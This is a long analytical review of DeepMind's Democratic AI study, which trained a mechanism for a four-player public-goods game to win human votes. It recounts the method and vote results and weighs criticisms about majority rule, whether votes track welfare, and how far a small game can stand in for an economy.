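# Criticisms of Raphael Köster's Democratic AI and the authors' responses

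## What Democratic AI did and what its authors claimed

Democratic AI is a method for training an AI system to design a rule that people will vote for. Raphael Köster (Koster in print), Jan Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2022. They used it to design a rule for sharing the proceeds of a group's joint investment, and tested the rule on people who played an online game for real money. It won more votes than three rival rules with roots in political philosophy. Objections to the work, several of which the authors raised themselves, concern a majority's power to override a minority, the use of votes to measure what is good for people, the relevance of a four-player game to an economy, and the word "democratic".

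In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns what people do into what each of them receives, such as an auction or a tax schedule. Devising such rules is called mechanism design, and a designer normally starts by picking a goal. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe an earlier AI system for setting taxes, the AI Economist, whose planner maximised productivity multiplied by equality. Somebody on the research team had to choose that goal. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, wanted to take this choice out of researchers' hands and proposed maximising votes instead. They reasoned that people disagree about fairness, that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that societies already use voting to settle such disagreements. They offered the method as an approach to value alignment,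 the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour people prefer.

### The game and the three rival rules

Four people play a game of ten rounds. Each player receives a fixed endowment of coins at the start of every round. The head player gets 10 coins, and the three tail players get equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player then privately splits the coins between a private account, where they keep their value, and a public fund, which is multiplied by 1.6. A mechanism divides the whole fund among the four players, and each player's return for the round is their share plus the coins they kept.

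Each coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins. If the mechanism splits the fund equally, the contributor gets back 0.4 coins, so the group gains 0.6 coins while the contributor loses 0.6. Everyone would like the others to contribute, but nobody has a selfish reason to contribute, which game theorists call a social dilemma.

The first of the three rival rules, strict egalitarian, pays every player equally. The libertarian rule pays in proportion to coins contributed, so each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the share of endowment contributed, on the principle that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting position. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had already used these three labels in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, which estimated how common each ideal was among players who first produced money and then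 divided it.

An example round shows how far the rules diverge. The head player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three tail players have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund is (5 + 4 + 4 + 4) × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides it in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed. That fraction is 0.5 for the head player and 1 for each tail player, so the head player receives 1/7 of the fund and each tail player 2/7.

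| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's return, with 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends this round with fewer than the 10 coins they started with. Contributing all 10 would also have left them with a loss, since the payout would have been 8.8. The tail players like the rule, but it gives the head player, who has the most to contribute, a reason to stop contributing.

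Players responded to these incentives in a first experiment with 756 people. Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian sharing and that head players' contributions rose under the libertarian rule. In unequal groups under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute while the head player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a rule therefore has to treat the three tail players well without discouraging contributions from the head player, whose coins make up much of the fund.

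### Training the designer

Letting an untrained AI system practise on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained virtual players to stand in for them. These were neural networks that predicted how many coins a given person would contribute next, based on everybody's endowments, contributions and payouts so far. The training set consisted of 4,809 ten-round pilot games, played under many different rules and endowments, according to the preprint that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) posted in January. The researchers tuned the networks against the play of another 384 people, whose games were not in the training set.

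The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning payout divided by endowment. The authors therefore set the chance that a virtual player votes for mechanism A over mechanism B at

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the player's relative payouts under each mechanism, summed over the game. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and 1.4 is its slope. When the two sums are equal the vote is a coin toss. An advantage of 1, which is one extra endowment's worth of coins over the whole game, raises the chance to 80%. For a tail player on 4 coins a round that takes 4 extra coins. For the head player it takes 10, and 4 extra coins would lift the chance only to about 64%. The authors report that a wide range of other slopes led to similar rules.

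Training also required an election opponent. To choose one, Köster and his colleagues defined a family of rules that blends the three rivals, using two parameters. One sets how much a payout depends on a player's own contribution rather than other people's, and the other sets how much it depends on contributions measured in coins rather than as shares of endowment. They ran every sampled rule against every other in simulated elections. Liberal egalitarian did best, though only narrowly ahead of its nearest rivals (it won 53.3% of virtual votes against libertarian), and became the opponent in training.

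The designer is another neural network. In each round it receives the four players' endowments, contributions and shares of endowment contributed, with no record of earlier rounds, and outputs four fractions, adding up to one, that set each player's share of the fund. At each of 10,000 training steps, the researchers simulated 512 pairs of games, with one game in each pair under the network's current rule and the other under the liberal egalitarian rule. They collected 2,048 virtual votes and adjusted the network to raise the expected number of votes for its rule. They then froze the rule, tested it on new people, added the new data to the training set for the virtual players, and repeated the process. The final rule is the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

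So votes replaced one of the researchers' choices, but the researchers still picked the game, the voting formula and the field of opponents. Köster and colleagues say in the supplement that they chose the opponents, and they count this as an advantage because it keeps people in control of the process.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) showed in a follow-up, *HCMD-zero*, that the choice of opponent mattered less than one might fear. They started from a random rule and had groups play two games under it, then vote for the one they preferred. The designer could learn what voters liked from chance differences between the two games. It then trained against copies of itself. After seven cycles it reached a rule similar to HCRM, with about a quarter as much data (1,242 games) and no rival rule in training.

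### The rule and its votes

HCRM starts from the liberal egalitarian idea and pays people according to the share of their endowment that they contribute. It departs from that idea when a player contributes less than about half of their endowment, and gives that player back almost nothing. Balaguer and colleagues describe the version they found as a threshold below which the rule treats any contribution as defection. The head player in the worked round, who contributed exactly half, would be at about the point where the payout begins to rise. HCRM thus redistributes towards people who start with less and harshly treats free riders, who live off others' contributions. When all four players have the same endowment, there is nothing to redistribute, and the rule overpaid generous contributors. Tacchetti and colleagues suspect that this helped people find out sooner that contributing is profitable.

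Nobody told the players the rules, so they had to work them out for themselves. Each group first played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B". One of the two was HCRM, and their order varied. After each round, the players saw everyone's contributions and payouts. They then voted for a referee and played four more paid rounds under one of the two. A lottery weighted by the group's votes picked the referee, so a three-to-one split gave the more popular one a 75% chance. Players had no reason to vote tactically, because an extra vote always helped the referee it went to. Since a group's majority could lose the draw, the paper's "majoritarian election" refers to votes added up across groups.

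Koster and colleagues report that HCRM won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian mechanism, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. All three results were statistically significant after a correction for dependence between the votes of the four players in each game.

The last figure is probably a little too high. The text of the paper gives it as 951 votes out of 1,744, but the preprint's table of votes for each endowment level adds up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The table is more likely to be right, because the authors report 4,776 participants in their first three experiments, and the separate groups add up to that total only with 1,768. HCRM still won, but its lead over the best rival was modest and varied with the level of inequality. The follow-up gave a similar result. The new rule won 54.3% of the vote against liberal egalitarian, with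 a p-value just under 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

The authors also compared HCRM with a second AI-designed rule, the rational mechanism, which they had trained with simulated players that based their choices only on their own return. 57.2% of voters preferred HCRM.

A further experiment compared HCRM with human referees. The researchers recruited 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees trained for between half an hour and an hour. They completed a tutorial and a quiz, then practised on three ten-round games with virtual players, learning after each game how many votes they would have received. They then divided the fund for groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. New players experienced both a human referee and HCRM, and 62.4% of them voted for HCRM. The researchers had delayed HCRM's decisions to imitate human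 timing, and it took longer than the human referees on average (40 seconds against 33), so speed does not explain the result. The human referees responded less to players' contributions than HCRM did. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they under-rewarded tail players who contributed generously from their small endowments.

How much this result shows about human designers is open to doubt. Köster and colleagues concede that the referees had far less training data than the AI, but think that a lifetime of dealing with fair and unfair treatment still makes them a strong comparison. The paper's other results suggest a weaker reading, that HCRM beat people who had practised for an hour and were deciding round by round. At the same endowments, it won only 51.8% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a human idea that a philosopher had had time to think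 through.

### The claim as published

In their abstract, Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI "a proof of concept for value-aligned policy innovation". In the discussion they reject the idea of "AI government" and describe the method as a way of doing research, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". They leave it to elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any policy it produces. On DeepMind's website they described a demonstration "in a simple game". They also put the human data and analysis code online, so outsiders can check the vote counts.

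The publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Vice's headline, *Google's 'Democratic AI' Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America*, drew a comparison that no experiment in the paper supports, although the article quotes Balaguer as saying that the team had explored the question "in a toy domain". *'Democratic AI' makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, a press release from the University of Exeter, where the co-author Oliver Hauser is an economist, said that players liked the AI's rule better than "any human-designed system". The study had tested three such systems and 61 briefly trained referees. In the same release, Hauser called the approach "only a prototype".

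The authors should not be held to those headlines, but they did make some claims that go beyond the game. On the DeepMind page, Köster and colleagues wrote that learning from votes may make AI systems less likely to adopt unsafe or unfair policies, and that the method "ensures" that the AI produces "human-compatible solutions". Four-player games about coins cannot establish either claim, so critics can fairly challenge both.

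The authors' later writing is more guarded. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the whole field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage, with nothing ready for use on matters as sensitive as the redistribution of wealth. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to manage a shared resource so as to maximise the players' total long-run earnings. They listed the earlier reliance on votes among the "simplifying assumptions" they were now dropping.

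## Majorities, minorities and who the voters were

Koster and colleagues warn that their own method, Democratic AI, may inherit a flaw of other democratic procedures, the "tyranny of the majority", in which a majority votes to override the interests of a minority. They add that people already worry about AI deepening existing discrimination. Connor Wright repeated the warning in his October 2022 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, similarly objected that democracy is more than majority rule, but did not examine how minorities fared in the game.

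The authors call the problem "less acute" for the question they studied, because they modelled the endowments on real income distributions, where disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. The minority in the game is therefore the head player, who starts with the most. The authors also suggest that researchers could write protections for minorities into the training objective, much as countries write them into law.

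In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues describe how such protections might work. The designer would still be trained to win votes, but under constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups. They say they are "not advocating for or against such an approach", only pointing out that their method allows it. They report no rule trained this way, so it is unknown how many votes such a rule would lose. Someone would also have to choose which groups to protect and how strongly, a decision that voting was meant to take away from researchers.

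### Which minorities the game contains

Many people would rather a majority override the richest player than the poorest. But the "less acute" reply depends on how Koster and colleagues chose to set up the test. They write on DeepMind's website that they "ensured" that the minority consisted of better-endowed players. The training method doesn't guarantee this. In a town where most people are comfortable and a few are poor, the same method would mostly count the votes of comfortable people.

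Real populations also contain poor minorities, since the poorest tenth is outnumbered nine to one. In the test games, the three tail players always had identical endowments, so nobody was poorer than the majority. Koster and colleagues report that the pilot data used to train the virtual players included 300 games with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, in which one player was much poorer than the other three. However, they trained the designer only on groups with one head player and three equal tail players, and they report no votes from the games with a single poor player.

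The reply also leaves out people whose beliefs, for instance about fairness, put them in a minority. The virtual players had no such beliefs and voted only on their own relative payouts. Real players could vote on principle, and some may have. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a person's choice was which referee they thought would leave them better off, but which referee they thought was fairer also predicted it. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested. The questionnaire did not cover people's general principles, so there is no way to tell whether those with an uncommon view of fairness lost out.

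The designer's one safeguard is that it treats the four seats as interchangeable, so it cannot learn a rule such as "never pay player 2". But endowments are among its inputs, so it can still learn to treat rich and poor players differently.

### How the objective weighs the players

The designer's objective is the expected number of votes across all four players, three of whom are tail players and one the head player. In unequal groups, the tail players' votes are also easier to win, because virtual players vote on relative payout. One extra coin raises relative payout by 0.5 for a tail player with an endowment of 2, by 0.25 for a tail player with an endowment of 4, and by only 0.1 for the head player, whose endowment is 10. These figures follow from the published voting formula, but the authors do not report them.

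An extra coin also affects a vote most when the voter is undecided, because the logistic curve is steepest there. If both players are indifferent between the two rules, the coin raises the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 58.7% for the tail player on 4 coins and to 53.5% for the head player. If that tail player is already 8 coins ahead over the whole game, another coin adds only about 1.6 percentage points, so giving it to an undecided head player would gain more votes.

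The objective therefore gives the designer some reason to please everyone, but small gains to three players can still outweigh a large loss to the fourth. Suppose a rule pays each of the three tail players 4 coins more over the game than a rival rule would, and the head player 30 coins less. By the formula, each tail player has an 80% chance of voting for it, and the head player has about a 1.5% chance. Its expected share of the vote is 60.5%, although it pays out 18 coins less in total.

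A poor minority might do better under this formula than expected. In a group with endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2, an extra coin would raise the poor player's relative payout five times as much as anybody else's, so that player's vote would take the fewest coins to win. The authors report no election with real voters in such a group, so it is unknown whether this would protect poor minorities in practice.

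The method is also less majoritarian than its authors' language suggests. Tacchetti and colleagues, for instance, write of "a simple majority rule", but the objective counts every vote equally. A designer that needed a majority in each group would aim for three votes out of four and gain nothing from a fourth.

For example, if each tail player had a 90% chance of supporting a divisive rule and the head player had a 10% chance, the rule would receive 2.8 votes on average. A consensus rule that each of the four players had a 70% chance of supporting would receive the same average, so the training objective ranks the two rules equally. But a designer seeking majorities would choose the divisive rule, despite the head player's likely opposition, because it would win three or more votes in 75% of groups, compared with 65% for the consensus rule.

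The players' own election was not a majority vote either, because the lottery that picked the referee for the bonus round was equivalent to drawing one of the four ballots at random. A head player who disagreed with all three tail players still had a one-in-four chance of getting the referee they wanted. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the tail players together still had three times the head player's weight in the lottery.

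### When a rule neglects the rich player

The rational mechanism, the second AI-designed rule, favoured the tail players much more strongly. In unequal groups, it paid out mainly to them and neglected the head player. According to Koster and colleagues, the simulated players used to train it contributed out of self-interest but voted by the same formula as the virtual players.

When real people played under this policy, head players soon stopped contributing, groups produced a lower surplus than under HCRM, and 57.2% of voters (421 of 736) preferred HCRM. Koster and colleagues infer that people do not want a policy that addresses only the interests of a less well-endowed majority.

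The result offers some reassurance about head players, but only because they had bargaining power: they could withhold their coins. The head player holds 10 of the group's 22 coins at endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and 10 of 16 at endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2. A rule that drives the head player away shrinks the fund that the tail players want to share, so a designer seeking the tail players' votes has to keep the head player contributing. A player with 2 coins in a group that has 32 could withhold everything with little effect on the others, and a religious or ethnic minority may have nothing that the majority needs.

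Even for head players, the evidence is weaker than the overall vote suggests. In the preprint's table of votes, HCRM won by only 74 votes to 70 when endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, and by 82 to 66 when they were 10, 2, 2 and 2. Its combined share, 156 of 292 votes (53.4%), could easily occur by chance if voters were evenly split. HCRM's clear wins came at the two milder levels of inequality, where it took 194 of 296 votes (65.5%). The authors write that neglecting the head player failed "even in the most unequal endowment conditions", but the votes in those conditions do not clearly support this.

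### How the vote changed with inequality

The liberal egalitarian rule was HCRM's strongest rival. The preprint by Koster and colleagues lists the votes between the two at each level of inequality, and the shares HCRM won in simulated elections among virtual players.

| Endowments | Real votes for HCRM | Share of real votes | Share of virtual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 162 of 372 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
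| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 172 of 332 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 191 of 328 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 186 of 364 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 240 of 372 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Koster and colleagues pool the two most unequal conditions in the text of the published paper. They report a share of 47.4% and no reliable difference between the rules, so someone who reads only the text would not learn of the 43.5%. Their p-value of 0.897 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a win for HCRM but not a loss. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.19 for the same pooled share.

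The 43.5% does not prove a defeat. The 372 votes came from 93 groups of four, and the members of each group had just played the same two games together, so their votes were not independent. The authors give no separate test for this condition. They also mention in the preprint that simulations had found liberal egalitarian to be optimal at 10, 2, 2 and 2, so a draw was about the best the designer could have achieved there.

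About four-fifths of HCRM's overall lead over liberal egalitarian (108 of 134 votes) comes from groups in which everyone had the same endowment. These groups have no rich or poor player to override, and the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules become identical in them. In the other groups, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%), practically a tie. The votes alone therefore give little reason to think that the AI found a better compromise between rich and poor than the liberal egalitarian rule offered.

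These figures rely on the preprint's table, which does not match the vote total in the published text. *Publisher Correction* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, August 2022) corrected how a co-author's name appeared but did not change the vote total.

A fuller test of the tyranny objection would include how the head players voted. Köster and colleagues plot head and tail players' votes separately but discuss only the totals in the text. The data are public, so anyone can run the comparison.

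### The electorate

The designer learned from virtual voters, but the table suggests that they poorly predicted how inequality would affect real votes. HCRM won between 51.0% and 51.9% of virtual votes at every level of inequality, while its share of real votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

The real voters were online workers whom Koster and colleagues recruited over about eight months through Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms where people do short tasks for money. They advertised the game to users in the UK and the US. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. The researchers recorded no identifiers or personal information. They used exclusion lists to stop people from joining twice, but concede that they could not be absolutely sure every participant was a different person.

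The study recorded no personal data, which protected the participants' privacy but means that nobody can compare the voters with the population of either country by age, income, education or politics, or reweight the votes to correct an imbalance, as pollsters do. Nor can anyone check whether HCRM appealed mainly to people on the left, or whether some demographic minority consistently voted against it. Without that second check, critics can look for a tyranny of the majority only among the roles players had in the game, not among demographic groups. If some people took part more than once, there were also fewer independent voters than the totals imply, though the authors report no sign that this was common.

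The experiment assigned the role of head player at random, so differences between head and tail players should come from their roles rather than their backgrounds. It also means that the "rich" players were not a sample of rich people, who might vote differently or withhold more.

The missing data also weaken the paper's argument that votes are a better guide than the choices of possibly unrepresentative AI researchers. Several thousand online workers are probably a more varied group than a research team, but the authors collected no data to show how representative the workers were.

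In their 2025 article, Tacchetti and colleagues, five of whom had worked on the original paper, discuss sampling as part of "group alignment", the problem of choosing a policy for people who disagree. Researchers who train AI on human preferences must decide whom to sample and how to combine what those people want. They write that the Democratic AI team used a popular crowdsourcing platform and a simple majority rule, which risks disenfranchising people with "legitimate minority views". They concede more here than the 2022 paper did, since they include people who are outnumbered because of their opinions and do not repeat the claim that the problem is less acute in this game.

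Tacchetti and colleagues suggest sampling carefully chosen stakeholders, as researchers did in an earlier project to design an algorithm for matching charitable donations to recipients. This could give a voice to the people a policy affects most, but somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. They also suggest using machine learning to help select representatives by lot, which leaves less to the organisers' judgement. To check that such a panel resembled the population, researchers would need the kind of personal data that the 2022 study did not record. Even on a perfectly representative panel, the majority could outvote minorities.

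They also propose more sophisticated voting rules. Elsewhere in the article they mention the Borda score, where voters rank the options and each rank earns points. Using it would require changing the experiment, because each player in Democratic AI compared only two referees, and with two options a Borda count always picks the same winner as a majority vote. Players would have to try at least three referees, for ten rounds each, before a Borda count could produce a different winner.

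## Whether votes measure welfare, and whether the game resembles an economy

Even with a representative panel and a better voting rule, votes might be the wrong thing to maximise. In *TiB 223*, a July 2022 issue of his newsletter on technology and politics, Matt Clifford saw a possible tension between "what we want and what is good for us". He thought an AI that learns to give people what they want, but not what is good for them, could fail in dangerous ways. He credited the point to a thread by the AI researcher David Dalrymple.

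Clifford adds that the authors acknowledge this possibility. In their discussion, Koster and colleagues ask whether a democratic objective is a good idea, but they answer in terms of majorities and minorities and don't discuss voters who misjudge their own interests.

Testing the objection requires a measure of what is good for the players, and Clifford doesn't propose one. Three possible measures in the game are a player's own earnings, the group's total earnings, and how equally the group shares them.

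### What the voters responded to

Koster and colleagues ran a logistic regression for each of HCRM's four rival algorithms to estimate how much each of three variables shifted the odds of a vote, with the other two held fixed. Each variable was measured as the difference between the two games a player had experienced. The table gives the t-statistics. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are conventionally significant.

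| Rival to HCRM | Payout relative to endowment | Payout in coins | Group's total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 |
| Rational mechanism | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Only relative payout predicted votes in all four comparisons with rival rules. The authors also call it the strongest predictor in every comparison, but payout in coins has the larger t-statistic in those with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The virtual players voted on relative payout alone, so their voting formula probably understated how much an extra coin mattered to a head player.

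Total contributions never predicted votes, although they determine how rich the group becomes. Players showed no detectable preference for a rule that enriched the group beyond what it paid them personally. Each contributed coin adds 0.6 coins to the group's earnings, so surplus equals 1 + 0.6 × (total contributions / total endowments), which ranges from 1 when nobody contributes to 1.6 when everybody contributes everything.

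The questionnaire results support this. Expected personal gain was the best predictor of votes, with a t-statistic of about 26. Beliefs about which referee was fairer, more transparent, better at encouraging collaboration or better for everyone predicted votes much less strongly, with t-statistics above 4. Beliefs about leniency were the only ones that did not predict votes. Players answered just after voting, so some may have been justifying their choice.

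### Payouts are not earnings

The virtual players' voting formula has a small version of Clifford's problem. It counts what a player receives from the public fund but not the coins the player keeps, although earnings include both.

Suppose rule A leads the head player to contribute all 10 coins each round and pays back 8.8 of them. Under rule B, the head player keeps all 10 coins each round and receives nothing from the fund. Over ten rounds, the head player earns 88 coins under A and 100 under B. But A's relative payouts add up to 8.8 and B's to zero, so the formula makes a virtual head player almost certain to vote for A.

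Relative payout was also the best predictor of real votes in the pilots, so real players may have given too little weight to the coins they kept, even though a chart after each round showed their full return. The published regressions have no term for total earnings, so they can't show whether this happened. If people did vote on payouts alone, a rule could win votes by encouraging contributions that left the contributors poorer.

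The omission does less harm to the group as a whole, because every contributed coin raises both total payouts and total earnings. The formula may even have helped the designer find a productive rule.

### Where votes and welfare agreed

The real players were well placed to judge the rules because they had money at stake and knew, before playing under either set of rules, that they would have to vote. Everyone whose earnings a rule could affect also had a vote on it.

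Under these conditions, votes mostly matched welfare, most clearly in the contest with the rational mechanism. HCRM won more votes and also produced a higher surplus, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Koster and colleagues also report that HCRM achieved a more favourable balance between surplus and equality than its rivals. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. They support this claim with plots, but the main text gives no test of the balance against the three philosophical rules, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

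In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer and colleagues found that their new rule matched the liberal egalitarian rule on productivity and inequality but won slightly more votes. If that small lead was real, it came from something other than higher productivity or lower inequality.

How well a rule serves people also depends on how much equality is worth. Under the libertarian rule, each player earns the most by contributing everything, so fully self-interested players would reach the maximum surplus of 1.6. Most voters still preferred HCRM. If that preference reduced groups' total earnings, someone who cares only about the total would call it a mistake, but someone who cares about the tail players might not. The authors used votes to settle this kind of disagreement. Clifford's objection is a good reason to worry about votes, but it doesn't settle who should decide what is good for people instead.

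### Effects that arrive after the vote

Votes and welfare agreed largely because little could carry over from one round to the next. Each player's endowment was the same in every round, whatever had happened before. A bad rule could discourage people from contributing, but it couldn't deplete their savings or a shared resource such as a fishery. Players also saw the rule's effects on earnings before they voted.

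In their later common-pool study (2025), Koster and colleagues used a game with a resource that players can exhaust. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a mechanism hands out units from the pool, and players decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can hold at most 200.

The timing of a vote can change its result in such a game. For example, two rules might both begin by giving each player 50 units. Under the first, players keep everything, so each earns 50 and the pool is gone. Under the second, each player returns about 35.7 units, which refills the pool and leaves each of them with about 14.3 a round. Players who judged only by their earnings so far would favour the first rule in a vote after one, two or three rounds. By the fourth round, each would have earned about 57 units under the second rule, and by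 the fortieth about 571. Players who could see the pool emptying might consider later rounds when they voted, but not if the damage were hidden.

In a first experiment with 160 groups, the AI's rule was trained on long-run earnings instead of votes. It produced total earnings about 150% higher than the best of three simple rules. That simple rule handed out units in proportion to what each player last returned. The AI's rule was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the simple rule.

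The team then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The fraction divided equally is (R / 200)^22, where R is the size of the pool, so it is about 10% when the pool holds 180 units and about half when it holds 194. In a later experiment, a retrained AI rule earned players more in total than this simple rule did, but players said they would rather play again under the simple rule, which they rated fairer and easier to understand.

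Of the authors' published results, this comes closest to showing a split between what people prefer and what earns them most. It doesn't show that players chose badly, since the simple rule shared earnings more equally, which they may have valued for its own sake. They rated only the rule they had just played under, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers had also explained how the simple rule worked, but told players under the AI only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, a designer trained on these ratings would have favoured a different rule from one trained on earnings.

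People voted only once in the main Democratic AI experiments, so the results can't show whether they would have voted the same way after a longer trial. Experience can matter, because when groups played three games in a row in a final experiment, total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI's rule but fell under the proportional rule.

### Smith's objections to the game

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, attacked the study and its press coverage in Mind Matters' *AI Would Run the World Better Than Humans, Google Research Claims*. He objected to the presumption that government exists only to divide the economic pie, when its policies also change the pie's size. He cited the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost because transfers cost something to administer and weaken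 the incentive to work.

The game does not divide a fixed pie. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, a group earns 22 coins a round if nobody contributes and 35.2 if everybody contributes everything, and the sharing rule affects where in that range it ends up. The rational mechanism lost votes because it paid head players too little and they stopped contributing, much as Okun would have expected. The game does leave out the cost of administering transfers, since the mechanism pays out the entire fund.

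Smith also finds it "hardly surprising" that an algorithm trained on earlier games chose a strategy that people had liked in those games. Köster and colleagues can answer part of this. They tested HCRM on new people, and they report that the virtual players' training data contained no games with endowments of 10, 6, 6 and 6 or 10, 8, 8 and 8. HCRM beat the liberal egalitarian rule clearly with the first set of endowments and narrowly with the second. Among players with equal endowments, the rational mechanism did about as well as HCRM, which won 71 of 148 votes. The rational mechanism was trained with simulated players that did not imitate human contributions, so copying those contributions can't explain HCRM's popularity in equal groups.

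The new players came from the same platforms as the earlier ones and played the same four-player game with the same multiplier. The pilots had also included earlier versions of HCRM. The tests show that the rule works on new people, but not whether it would work in a different game, let alone an economy.

Smith's broadest criticism is that governing involves far more than redistribution. In Mind Matters he lists education, infrastructure, the enforcement of laws and contracts, public safety, defence, and externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction). The criticism is valid, because the game has no outsiders and its public fund has little in common with public spending. The mechanism pays the whole fund back to individuals as coins, whereas people share the use of a road or an army. Nobody in the game works for their endowment, trades, borrows or moves to a group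 with a better rule. Smith was mainly answering headlines about AI governing America, and the authors also reject "AI government", but his list is still a good reason not to read HCRM as advice on taxes.

Köster and colleagues offer one link to real economies, noting that endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 have a Gini coefficient of 0.38, roughly that of contemporary Russia. The starting inequality is therefore realistic in size, but a four-player game can have the same Gini coefficient as a country and resemble it in very few other ways.

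Vice, in an otherwise enthusiastic article, cautioned that a rule players preferred wouldn't necessarily meet people's needs fairly in a larger population. Group size changes the incentives. Under equal sharing, each contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to its contributor in a group of four, but only 0.0016 in a group of 1,000. HCRM avoids much of this problem by tying payouts to a player's own contribution. But with 1,000 people and the same mix of endowments as in the 10, 4, 4, 4 game, each head player would hold 10 of 5,500 coins instead of 10 of 22, so one who stopped contributing would barely affect anyone else. A harsh rule might still lead many rich people to stop contributing at the same time, but a four-player game can't show how quickly that would happen or whether voters would connect it with the rule.

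### When virtual players mislead the designer

Democratic AI also depends on virtual players who respond to a new rule as people would. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but need people to play under that rule to build good models.

They concede that models built by imitation can perform poorly outside the situations in their training data. Such models also miss shifts between equilibria, the stable patterns a group's behaviour settles into. Their example is telephone adoption, which jumps once enough people have a telephone. Similarly, a model trained on a society where most people pay their taxes would have no examples of what happens once evasion becomes normal.

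Assuming that people simply maximise their own return causes other problems. Tacchetti and colleagues point to the AI Economist, an earlier tax-setting system whose simulated players behaved this way. It produced marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

They also warn that participants may game a mechanism. Somebody could train an AI player to disrupt it, and people who know that researchers will use their behaviour for training may act differently to sway the result. The Democratic AI experiments gave players little chance to do either, because nobody told them the rules and the lottery gave them no reason to vote tactically. Tax rules, by contrast, are public and can stay in force for years.

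HCRM would be especially vulnerable because it requires everyone's endowment as an input. The game always supplies this information, but people can hide income and wealth. In the earlier example round, the liberal egalitarian rule paid the head player 3.9 coins for contributing half of a 10-coin endowment. If the head player could hide the other 5 coins, the same contribution would look like 100% of a smaller endowment, and the payout would rise to 6.8. HCRM also bases payouts on the share of endowment contributed, so it would give people a similar reason to hide what they have. The authors report no test in which players could hide part of their endowment.

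### What the follow-up studies fix

*HCMD-zero* deals most directly with the paradox about training data, because Balaguer and colleagues retrained the virtual players on new human games in every cycle. Their data confirm that people's behaviour shifts as the rule changes. Virtual players trained on the first two batches of games predicted contributions in the fourth with a normalised error of 23.3%, compared with 13.8% for those also trained on the third.

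They also replaced the fixed voting formula with one learned from votes. Its inputs are the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players, so it could in principle account for the value of coins kept or a concern for others. This removes two of the original method's assumptions, but the objective is still votes and the game is the same.

The drawback is that people have to live under unfinished rules, starting with a random one. This may cost participants a little money in an online game, but it could ruin people in a real tax system. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method is viable only where such exploration is safe. For real problems, they suggest restricting the available rules in advance, for example by starting from simulations, which would return some of the choices to researchers.

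In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) addressed the fact that people keep learning after a rule takes effect. They trained the designer in two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated players adjusted their contributions over ten steps under a fixed rule to raise their own returns. In the outer loop, the researchers changed the rule to raise the players' average return over all ten steps, so the rule had to work while players were still adapting to it.

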